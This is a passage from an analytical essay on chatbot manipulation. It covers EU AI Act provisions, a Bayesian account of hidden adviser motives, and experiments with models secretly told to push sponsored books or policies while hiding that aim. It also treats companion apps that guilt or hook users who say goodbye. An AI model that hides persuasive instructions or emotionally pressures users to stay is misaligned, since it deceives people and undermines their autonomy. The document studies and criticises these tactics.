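Legislators have to decide whether to prohibit manipulative purposes, manipulative effects or both. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) discusses the version of Article 5 that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, before negotiators agreed the final law. That version prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", if these had "the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour. The prohibition applied only if the technique also impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

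Chang and colleagues take Article 5 to cover systems that have a manipulative effect unintentionally. The word "effect" supports this reading, but "purposefully" counts against it. The draft could be read as requiring that somebody use the technique on purpose, even if they don't mean it to distort anyone's behaviour. Article 5 might then not cover Dana's company, because nobody there chose the remark about friends. Franklin and colleagues, drawing on Carroll and colleagues, suggest instead that a system would count as purposefully manipulative if it acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human". This would bring Nyholm's "as if" into the law, along with the problem of deciding whether a habit left over from training is enough.

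A second prohibition in the draft might fit Dana's case better. It covered systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities, including their personality traits or their social or economic situation, with the objective or effect of materially distorting their behaviour. It did not include the word "purposefully". Loneliness in a new city could well be such a vulnerability, though a lawyer for the company might answer that "exploiting" it already implies a purpose.

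Dana would also have to show actual or likely significant harm, as both prohibitions require, and in her case that harm could be slow to appear. Franklin and colleagues criticise the draft for protecting people's behaviour but not their preferences. They warn that a system could change what someone wants long before this affects what they do. Dana might care a little less about her friends each week, yet make no decision that a court could examine until she skips a friend's wedding a year later.

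## Why it matters that the persuader's motive cannot be seen

We consider a persuader's purpose when deciding whom to believe, even if legislators may disagree about whether it matters. We listen to a car salesman differently from a friend who knows about cars, even if both recommend the same car, because the salesman earns money if we buy it. Lachman argues that chatbots are something new partly because they take this protection away. The nurse who asks the hospital's chatbot about extra shifts can't tell whether it answers in the nurse's interest, the hospital's, or nobody's.

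### What people know about persuaders

The standard account of this protection comes from consumer research. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. They called this persuasion knowledge, and it includes a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, why, and how. A car buyer's persuasion knowledge is separate from what they know about engines or the particular salesman. It includes knowing that salesmen often work on commission and sometimes invent deadlines, and that it helps to sleep on the decision. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, write that the original article has grown in importance since it was published.

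In this model, people can cope with persuasion without resisting it. A buyer who knows about the commission may still buy the car after checking the claims that the sale depends on. But recognising a tactic changes what it means to us. A salesman's compliment on our good taste becomes less pleasant once we notice that he says the same thing to everyone who stops at the expensive model.

Persuasion knowledge helps only if it comes to mind in time. The online chapter *Persuasion and attitude change* summarises a 2000 finding by the consumer researchers Campbell and Kirmani that whether people infer a persuader's motive depends on how accessible the motive is and how much mental capacity they have available. An exhausted nurse at the end of a shift may have very little mental capacity left.

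Chatbots also give people fewer clues about motive. Customers in a car showroom know that the staff want to sell cars. A workplace chatbot may help the nurse write to the bank in the morning and recommend extra shifts in the afternoon, in the same friendly tone. Most people also have only a few years of practice with chatbots, compared with decades of practice with shops.

### What a hidden motive costs the nurse

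A small calculation shows how much it helps to see an adviser's motive. Suppose the nurse starts out thinking the extra shifts are equally likely to be a good or a bad idea. A neutral adviser would say "take the shifts" 80% of the time when they are good for the nurse and 20% of the time when they are bad. An interested adviser, who wants the shifts filled, would say it 95% of the time when they are good and 85% of the time when they are bad.

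Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how confident the nurse should be that the shifts are good after hearing "take the shifts". Because the starting odds are even, this confidence equals the chance of hearing the advice if the shifts are good, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of hearing it if they are bad. For the neutral adviser this is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20), or 80%. For the interested adviser it is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. The interested adviser's recommendation barely raises the nurse's confidence above the initial 50%, because the adviser would probably have given it even if the shifts were bad.

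If the nurse thinks the adviser is equally likely to be neutral or interested, the chances of hearing the advice are 87.5% and 52.5%, the averages of the two advisers' figures. The nurse's confidence should then be 0.875 / (0.875 + 0.525), or 62.5%.

| Adviser, as far as the nurse knows | Says "take them" when good | Says "take them" when bad | Confidence that the shifts are good after "take them" | Confidence that they are good after "don't" |
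|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Interested | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Equally likely to be either | 87.5% | 52.5% | 62.5% | 21% |

Without knowing the adviser's motive, the nurse can do no better than 62.5% confidence, which is too low if the adviser is neutral and too high if the adviser has a stake in the answer. A nurse who needs to be 70% sure before giving up a day's rest would ignore the recommendation even if it came from a neutral adviser. A nurse who needs to be only 60% sure would take the shifts even if the adviser recommends them to nearly everyone. The hidden motive therefore harms even people who reason perfectly, as well as honest advisers, whose advice counts for less than it should. A nurse who mistakes the chatbot for a friend is worse off still, with 80% confidence when 53% would be justified.

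Knowing an adviser's motive can also make the advice more useful. If an adviser who wants the shifts filled tells the nurse not to take them, the nurse should listen, because advice that goes against the adviser's own interest is probably right. The table shows that this advice deserves nearly as much weight as the same advice from someone neutral.

Advice usually comes with reasons, and the nurse can check some of them, such as the hourly rate, without knowing who chose them. But an adviser's motive affects which facts the adviser mentions. Five true points in favour of the shifts are stronger evidence for taking them if the adviser would also have mentioned any points against them than if the adviser was looking only for points in favour.

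### Hidden and deniable purposes

Some philosophers define manipulation partly by the concealment of a purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". Othello, for example, knows that Iago is advising him but is wrong about why. Belohrad's view differs from the hidden-influence view, on which the target must be unaware of the influence itself. A concealed purpose may work by keeping the target from asking whether to resist, even when the target knows that someone is trying to influence them.

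Gregory Whitfield's version is less demanding. On his account, manipulators use methods that "obscure and render deniable" what they intend. A colleague who brings up your mortgage whenever the ward needs cover can always say they were worried about you, even if you suspect otherwise.

Neither view easily covers manipulation by people whose aims are obvious. When teenagers press a friend to smoke, the friend knows what they want. Whitfield's appeal to deniability may explain some guilt trips, since the guilt tripper can insist that they were only saying how they felt. It explains less when a teenager nags for a phone, because the teenager has nothing to deny. A hidden purpose seems common in manipulation, and often important, but not necessary.

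Both views fit the case in which the hospital has secretly instructed the chatbot to fill shifts, if we treat the chatbot's friendliness as the hospital's, as we treat a call-centre script as the company's. The chatbot's manner suggests concern for the nurse, while the hospital's real aim is to staff the ward. Whitfield's point about deniability may apply better here than it does to people, because the hospital can say that the model chose the words and the software supplier can say that the hospital set the goal.

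The views are harder to apply to the version in which nobody chose to dwell on the nurse's bills. If a colleague gave the same selective reply for private reasons, Belohrad could call it manipulation, because the colleague's real intention would differ from the one they projected. The chatbot's reply looks just as helpful, but there may be no real intention behind it that could differ from the apparent one. This supports Lachman, but only against accounts that define manipulation by hidden intentions. Klenk's account, which is based on what explains the choice of method, can still cover the reply.

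### Whose purpose is it?

If the hospital has written "encourage staff to accept open shifts" into the system prompt, it is hiding a motive that would reduce the nurse's confidence from 80% to 53% if the nurse knew about it. That is objectionable even if the shifts turn out well, because the nurse was relying on advice that deserved much less trust. A secret instruction to encourage rest would also deprive the nurse of information needed to judge the advice, although it seems kinder and most of us would mind it less. The nurse may have good reasons for wanting the money.

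Now suppose the hospital gave no such instruction. Training rewarded the model for replies that people liked, and people who are short of money like to hear about ways of earning it. Nobody has a motive to hide from the nurse, but the advice could be just as lopsided. The calculation depended only on how often each adviser recommends the shifts when they are good and when they are bad, and motives served only to label the two advisers. We ask about people's motives because they are a good clue to these frequencies. Even if nobody wanted it to, a chatbot could recommend the shifts to 85% of the people who ought to refuse them. A nurse who asked "who gains from telling me this?" might then correctly conclude that nobody had planned to gain from the advice, and trust it too much.

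As in Dana's case, whether this is objectionable depends largely on how carefully anyone tested the chatbot. A hospital that presents it as an impartial adviser without checking whether it is one has no grounds for that claim.

The nurse can also choose the chatbot's purpose. A nurse who has decided to rest might ask it to argue them out of accepting another shift. The chatbot would be as one-sided as the hospital's secret recruiter, but the nurse chose the side and knows to discount what it says. So one-sidedness isn't objectionable in itself. The chatbot could still do wrong by inventing medical risks. It could also read too much into a request, since a nurse who says "I need more money this month" hasn't asked to hear only the arguments for working.

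### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested hidden instructions much like the hospital's on 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. The paper also presents PUPPET, their classification of manipulative tactics and incentives. Participants chose an everyday question about work or education, money, privacy, health or relationships, and rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100. They then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated their belief again.

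Some participants talked to a model with a hidden incentive that could harm them. The model might encourage them to depend on it, treat overwork as normal, draw out unnecessary personal details, steer them towards sponsored products, or push a particular worldview. Others talked to a model with a hidden incentive that the researchers called prosocial, such as encouraging rest or pointing out cheaper options. A third group talked to a model with no hidden incentive.

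With harmful incentives, the model moved people's beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction. Prosocial incentives had no reliable effect, with average shifts of -2.8 points without the participant's profile and -0.4 with it. The profile made no significant difference under either kind of incentive. With no hidden incentive, beliefs rose by 3.5 points without a profile and fell by 0.5 with one.

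Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends. Their results don't quite show this, because there is another possible explanation. People who already believe rest is important can't move much further in that direction, while people who doubt that overwork is normal have much more room to change their minds. A fairer comparison would use harmful and prosocial statements that people initially believed to the same degree. Even so, the experiment suggests that an instruction to normalise overwork could affect someone in the nurse's position.

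This experiment doesn't show whether knowing about the incentive would have protected people, because no group learned about it before the conversation. Two other experiments from 2026 did compare hidden motives with disclosed ones, in shopping and in politics.

### When the recommendation is the advertisement

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes how advertising had reached AI services by early 2026. Google had put advertisements into its AI search summaries in 2024. OpenAI had started testing them in ChatGPT, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called them a "last resort". People could also buy products inside ChatGPT, and Amazon and Walmart had their own AI shopping assistants. By one industry estimate, about 23% of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025.

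The motive behind a clearly labelled advertisement beside an answer is fairly easy to see, and people can scroll past the advertisement or block it. The motive is much harder to see when the chatbot's own recommendation is the advertisement, because the model that answers the question also determines which products it praises and how it describes the rest. Salvi and colleagues tested the effects of such recommendations.

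Researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle titles, to receive after the study. Without telling the participants, they had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which offered five books at a time. In one version, the chatbot listed the sponsored book first but described it neutrally. In another, it had secret instructions to persuade people to choose that book.

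With the search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, and with the neutral chatbot 26.8% did. The difference was not significant, so a conversational format alone apparently mattered little. With the persuasive chatbot, the share was 61.2%, and the five models had broadly similar effects.

The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no more likely than the others to suit the reader. The chatbot's enthusiasm was therefore no guide to which of the five was best, and a reader who knew the reason for it would have had no reason to follow it. But only 22% of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot said they had noticed any bias. When the researchers also told the model to be subtle, 15% noticed, close to the 12% who thought they had seen bias on the search page. The subtle chatbot was less effective, but 40.7% of its users still chose a sponsored book.

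The researchers also tested an open version, in which they warned participants that the chatbot would promote some of the books and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". In this version, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly lower than the 61.2% without labels. The comparison is a little weak because the researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, and the margin of error allows for anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The labels may have reduced the chatbot's influence somewhat, but most of it remained.

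Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues infer that the persuasive chatbot had produced genuine conviction. That seems a generous reading, because most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost about seven dollars. After the researchers explained the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that the labels hadn't conveyed everything the explanation did.

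### Telling people that a chatbot means to persuade them

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had more success with a different disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). In late July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They chose the policies from Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, favouring ones on which people had changed their minds a lot. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and used the most effective instructions from those experiments, which told it to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.

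Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the text around the conversation differed. One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it. These carried the European Union's label for AI-generated content and explained that participants were talking to an AI chatbot. Participants had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds.

A third group saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and not to mention this. The card named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and explained that it would present facts, data and expert opinions. During the conversation, the banner reminded people that "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

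Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The researchers could rule out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Support rose by only 6.3 points when the chatbot's intention was disclosed. The reduction appeared both for policies the researchers expected to be easier to argue for and for harder ones.

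People who knew the chatbot's intention were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them. They reported arguing back more and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also stayed in the conversation, writing slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure. This is roughly how Friestad and Wright would expect people to cope once they recognise a persuasion attempt. But the researchers asked about arguing back only after measuring opinions, so they can't show that it caused the smaller shift in opinion.

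The warning halved the chatbot's influence, but that doesn't show it improved anyone's judgement, because the experiment measured how far opinions moved and not whether people had good reasons for them. The nurse in the calculation discounts advice by the right amount, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants may have discounted it too much or too little. If a claim about housing was accurate and relevant, a reader who dismissed it because of the warning ended up worse informed. Some participants may also have changed their minds but been reluctant to admit it after being warned that someone was trying to persuade them.

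### Why one disclosure worked and others didn't

The AI label failed mainly because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In all three groups, 98 or 99% of participants said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Inattention can't explain the result, since almost everyone who had seen the label recalled it. Knowing that an adviser is a machine also doesn't reveal which way it is biased, if at all. In the nurse's calculation, learning that the adviser is an AI would not change the odds that it is neutral rather than interested.

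The success of the longer disclosure is hard to explain, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had told everyone that the conversation was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". Even people who saw no disclosure therefore had some idea of the motive. The extra effect must have come from something more specific, perhaps the blunt warning, the description of the method, or the discovery that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal. Such instructions are a separate reason for distrust, because honest advisers don't usually need them. The researchers tested all these elements together, so they can't say which part made the difference.

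The "Sponsored" labels and the warning also disclosed a motive, so the lack of a clear effect in the shopping experiment needs another explanation. Perhaps the labels gave readers information about the books when they needed information about the advice. Salvi and colleagues analysed how the persuasive chatbot wrote. It described sponsored books at greater length, and it often attached caveats to the other books or gave them a flat sentence with no reason to read them. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot treated the alternatives in these ways, and this association was stronger than for any form of praise. The model chose its own tactics in each conversation, so the association may not be causal. But it wrote in nearly the same way when the labels were present, and nothing marked its lukewarm remarks about the unsponsored books as part of the promotion, so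 a reader who ignored the praise for a labelled book could still have been put off the others.

The two experiments also measured different things, a choice of book in one and support for a policy on a 100-point scale in the other. Someone choosing among five unfamiliar books has little to go on besides the recommendation, and the researchers had asked participants not to look anything up. If the books seem equally good, even a recommendation that deserves little trust is enough to settle the choice. The interested adviser in the nurse's example raises confidence only from 50% to 53%, but a person who has to pick one of two otherwise equal options may as well pick the one at 53%. On the policy scale, discounting the chatbot's advice that heavily would make the shift much smaller. Some readers may therefore have seen the label, trusted the chatbot less, and sensibly chosen the sponsored book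 anyway.

Familiarity may matter too, since people have scrolled past "Sponsored" labels for years, whereas a card that quotes a chatbot's secret instructions still surprises them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their disclosure could weaken as people get used to it. The obvious next experiment would show book buyers the shopping chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to make the sponsored book more attractive than the rest. If most of them still chose the sponsored book, the wording of the labels would not have been the main problem.

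### What Article 50 leaves hidden

These results bear on a rule that took effect days after Rauchfleisch and Jungherr finished collecting their data. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots, and of other AI systems that interact directly with people, to ensure that users know they are dealing with AI. It doesn't prescribe a particular design.

A duty to identify the AI would do almost nothing for the nurse, who knows that the workplace assistant is a chatbot. The nurse needs to know whether the hospital has told it to fill shifts, which the duty doesn't cover. The duty is still useful where people might otherwise mistake an AI for a human. Someone who confides in what they take to be a human has good reason to want the truth, whether or not it makes them harder to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also limit their conclusion to direct conversations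 and leave open whether labels help in social media feeds, where people may not know who or what produced a post.

They suggest the EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, as a better model. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. Advertisers that use personal data to target people must also explain the main targeting criteria. The regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but a similar rule could require the hospital to display a sentence that most nurses would know how to interpret, such as "Your employer has instructed this assistant to encourage you to accept open shifts."

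Such a rule would have to be compulsory. People who learned of the chatbot's intention in the British experiment thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. If disclosure were voluntary, honest operators would face this disapproval while secretive ones kept their full influence. Campaigns with good aims, such as a health service's effort to encourage vaccination, would face it too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit, since an operator could misreport its purpose. Salvi and colleagues doubt that disclosure is enough for shopping chatbots. They suggest separating the system that recommends products from the one that sells them, having independent auditors inspect system prompts, or restricting the persuasive techniques the chatbots may use.

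Quoting instructions is also less practical when they are long. The campaign chatbot had a single goal that fitted on a card, but a hospital's system prompt could run to several pages, with one line about open shifts among instructions on tone, privacy and sick notes. Showing nurses the whole prompt would be fully transparent, but few of them would notice that line.

Disclosing intentions can't help when a chatbot's bias comes only from its training. The hospital could truthfully state that it had given no instructions about shifts, and the nurse would then have more reason to take the advice as neutral, even if it wasn't. Disclosing how the chatbot behaves would be more useful. The supplier could test it on invented nurses, some of whom could easily manage another shift and some of whom plainly ought to rest, and publish how often it told each group to accept. The nurse needs those two percentages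 to work out how far to trust it.

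## Why it matters whether the user can leave

A nurse who distrusts the hospital's chatbot doesn't have to work out how biased it is, because the nurse could stop asking it about shifts. Lachman contrasts chatbots with billboards and salesmen partly because we can walk away from those. A chatbot can be hard to give up, even though ending a single conversation with it is easier than getting out of a car showroom.

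### Conversations, services and effects

An exit option is a real opportunity to end an influence without more hardship than the person can bear. Almost everyone can leave a conversation with a chatbot, but leaving a service is harder because the person also gives up whatever else it did for them. A nurse who stops using the hospital's platform might lose access to the rota as well as its AI's advice, and someone who deletes a companion app might lose a character with a year of their life in its memory.

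Escaping an *effect* is a different problem, because leaving doesn't undo it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some of the change in opinion was still present a month after the chat. If Dana deletes her chatbot, she may go on believing that her friends don't understand her until she learns something new, such as that one of them was in hospital. The same is true of salesmen. We can avoid buying a car by walking out of the showroom before we sign, but walking out afterwards doesn't cancel the purchase.

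### What the person gains

Users who can leave can limit their exposure to manipulation. Irving can nag Tonya only while she stays in the room. Being able to leave helps most against influence that builds up slowly, and less against influence that works within minutes, as with the chatbots Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

A user who can leave can also get a second opinion. The nurse can ask a colleague or another chatbot about the shifts, although a chatbot built on the same model may have the same bias. This helps Dana less, because the chatbot's remark lowered her opinion of the people who could have corrected it.

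Finally, the risk of losing people can restrain a persuader. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways in which managers learn that their organisation is failing. Some customers or members leave, which he called exit, and others stay and complain, which he called voice. In *Exit Left* (2017), Taylor emphasises Hirschman's two claims about how exit and voice interact. The first is that exit can weaken voice. When a state school gets worse, the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it are often the first to move their children to private schools. The second, which Taylor thinks readers have neglected, is that a credible threat to leave makes complaints more effective. A husband is more likely to listen to his wife if he knows she could afford to divorce him.

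Both claims apply to chatbots. A company that depends on subscriptions has reason to listen to customers who might cancel. But the users most likely to leave a manipulative chatbot are those who notice what it is doing. Once they leave, the company hears mainly from people who haven't noticed or don't mind. Losing its critics could therefore make the chatbot worse if the company trains the next model on the remaining users' approval.

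### Power over people who stay

Republican political theorists (the name refers to an old tradition of thought about freedom, not the American party) also value exit because it protects people from domination. Philip Pettit, the best known of them, understands political freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they have "the capacity to interfere with impunity and at will" in some of the other's choices, even if they never use it. A husband who could mistreat his wife without consequences dominates her even if he is kind. Taylor argues that the surest protection is a real possibility of leaving, which requires liberal divorce laws, effective restraining orders and a reasonable chance of a job.

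The hospital can rewrite its chatbot's system prompt whenever it likes. If it never slants the advice about shifts, nobody has manipulated the nurse, but a republican political theorist could still object that the nurse's protection from slanted advice depends on the hospital's goodwill. This objection assumes that slanting advice counts as interfering with a choice, which seems reasonable if the slant is bad enough. The objection is weak if the nurse can easily ignore the chatbot, and stronger if the nurse has to use it to arrange shifts.

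An arrangement that is hard to leave doesn't always involve domination. In one of Pettit's examples, you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell them to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. If you ask for the key tonight and your friend refuses, they don't dominate you, because they are following your earlier instruction. Someone who sets a study app to argue with them whenever they try to stop early is in much the same position.

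### Manipulation with the door open

If Raz is right that manipulation distorts how people decide but leaves their options alone, then being able to leave doesn't show that someone wasn't manipulated. Iago manipulated Othello even though Othello could have stopped listening to him. People can also be unable to leave without being manipulated. A passenger on a long flight may be stuck next to someone who explains, honestly and with sound arguments, why people should save more for retirement. The neighbour is a nuisance but is using rational persuasion.

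Whether a person can leave mainly affects how easily they can resist an influence and how wrong it is to exert it. A message that plays on a nurse's unpaid bills is worse if the nurse has to read it to see the rota than if it hangs on a poster in the corridor. On accounts that treat some manipulation as pressure, what a person would lose by leaving can also help to identify such manipulation, and a user would seem to lose nothing by saying goodbye to a chatbot.

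### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with a character who acts as a friend or partner. About half of the users of one such app, Replika, have romantic relationships with their companions, according to earlier research described in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (Harvard Gazette, 2025). *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises an audit and a series of experiments on what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

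For the audit, the researchers held short conversations with six apps and ended each one with a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people sorted them by tactic. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or described the chatbot holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

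The most commonly quoted figure is that 37% of replies used at least one of these tactics, given as over one-third in De Freitas's 2026 summary. That is the average for five of the apps, which ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the share to 31% of all 1,200 replies. Flourish's result suggests that companies can avoid such replies, but the audit couldn't show whether the other companies wanted them or had only trained their models to keep people talking.

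Some of the replies may also have been in character. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users sometimes choose characters with difficult personalities. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Character.AI character called "possessive boyfriend". A person who picks that character has good reason to expect it to object when they leave.

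The experiments involved about 3,300 American adults. In one, 1,161 people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. An "End Conversation" button then appeared, but participants could carry on for up to ten more minutes. They didn't know they would earn a little extra for staying. In another experiment, different people read a similar exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

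| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
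| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The widely reported rise of up to 14-fold refers to the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply, and it is so large partly because people sent hardly any after a neutral farewell. The most effective reply added about three messages and 82 seconds to the conversation. That is a small effect on one evening, but it could add up for someone who says goodbye to a companion every night.

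People's questionnaire answers suggested that they kept talking out of curiosity after "one more thing", and out of anger after all five replies. Angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words but didn't stay longer, so they may have sent a quick retort and left. Enjoyment didn't keep people talking, and neither did guilt, perhaps because they felt they owed little to a chatbot they had met fifteen minutes earlier. In a further experiment, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on much of a relationship.

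### Did these people lack an exit?

Participants could leave by clicking a button on the screen and then clicking again to confirm, so by any ordinary standard they had an exit option. They also knew they could leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. One wrote "You can't stop me". More than two fifths replied politely, as if it would be rude to leave abruptly.

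So these people were not trapped, but existing accounts of manipulation can still explain what was wrong with the messages. "I want to say one more thing" leads the user to expect something worth hearing, and if the chatbot has nothing in particular to add, the user stays because of a false belief. "I exist solely for you" can make the user feel guilty about harming someone, and that guilt is misplaced if there is nobody to harm. Noggle's mistake account covers both messages, just as it would cover a shop assistant who calls out "just one thing!" to every customer who reaches the door.

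Anger is harder to classify. A person who stays to tell a chatbot that it is being creepy may be right, and has made no obvious mistake. Klenk could still call the chatbot's message manipulative if the system produced it only because such messages keep people in the chat. It wouldn't matter to him whether they stayed out of curiosity, anger or politeness.

The last column of the table shows why users' freedom to leave doesn't reliably discipline companies. People disliked the clinging and grabbing replies and said they would be more likely to give up an app that used them. The curiosity hook kept people longest and didn't make them any more inclined to quit. A company that removed every tactic that drove customers away could therefore end up keeping the most effective one. In an interview in Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people aren't very good at detecting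 this kind of manipulation. But they did rate the hook as somewhat more manipulative than a neutral farewell, and his 2026 summary adds that curiosity holds people less when they perceive manipulative intent. These ratings were also of an imaginary app, and people may behave differently when they have a real companion to lose.

### When leaving costs a job

The nurse can close the hospital's chatbot at any time, but may have to change jobs to stop using it altogether. Taylor discusses a similar problem with bad bosses. The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh doubts that being able to quit protects workers well enough, because looking for another job is expensive and risks unemployment and poverty. Hsieh would give workers a right to contest decisions from inside the firm, for instance through a union. Taylor would rather make leaving easier, through measures such as a basic income, because he worries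 that people with the power to police workplaces will abuse it.

Taylor accepts that making it only a little easier to leave can hurt the people who most need protection. The people best able to leave go first, and those who remain have fewer allies. A nurse with savings might move to a hospital with a less pushy system. A nurse in debt after a divorce would stay, and would also be more likely to be swayed by an argument about money.

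Hsieh's remedy seems to suit this case better than Taylor's, since few nurses would change hospitals over a chatbot, and a threat to do so wouldn't be very credible. But the hospital could also make the chatbot itself easier to leave by letting nurses arrange their shifts with a person instead. They could then escape the chatbot's influence and keep their jobs.

### When leaving hurts

Some users find it painful to leave because they have become attached. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. The sadness users felt when conversations ended, measured weekly, rose by nearly two percentage points a week on average, and faster with chatbots that sought a relationship. Attachment was strongest when the chatbot sought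 a relationship only moderately, so a company that wanted to keep its users might do better with a chatbot that didn't seek one too strongly.

People also expect to miss their companions. In a survey described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing a favourite app, car or game character. Only the loss of a pet ranked higher. The users didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed than by other losses, which suggests they had something closer to grief in mind.

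Open distress about separation may be uncommon. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined transcripts of conversations with AI companions. Among those that showed emotional overreliance, only two (2.8%) contained such distress, but it came up 27 times in those two. The problem may therefore be serious but limited to a few people.

People can be sad to leave an AI companion without being trapped, just as they are sad when a good holiday ends. A companion that makes someone less lonely gives them a reason to stay. It is more troubling when people stay for the companion's sake. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew that the companion was a program but worried about what would become of her if he could no longer log in. Other users describe guilt about "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account, and some companions reportedly reply that they are hurt or afraid. If the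 companion has no feelings, such replies make it harder to leave by falsely suggesting that leaving would hurt it.

New York has legislated against some of this for children. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that a law Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026 bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. In a memo described in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the law's sponsor complains of chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside. Targeting this behavior seems better than making chatbots remind users at intervals that they are not human, as most American bills would. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, tells Karpas that very few users doubt that.

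### What stays behind when the user goes

A person can stop using a companion chatbot for good while the company keeps what they confided in it. Character.AI, a service on which chatbots play friends, therapists and lovers, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced a sale of all or nearly all of its assets. Forty-two attorneys general objected. They say the company's data include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026).

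On 2 December, Character.AI named the winning bidder for its platform in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed in November with backing from a New York investment company. Its bid of more than $32 million is subject to the court's approval at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says users' information will move with the platform so that they can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that no accounts or data of under-18s will transfer.

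For someone who talks to a Character.AI companion every night, this is probably good news. Knox and colleagues list a product's sudden closure among the harms that companions can cause, and mention that owners of Sony's robot dogs held mourning ceremonies after repairs ended. But someone who stopped using the app last year without deleting their account may now find that a firm they have never heard of owns a record of their worst months. A single rule would not suit both users, because deleting every chat would protect the one who left but take the companion away from the one who stayed.

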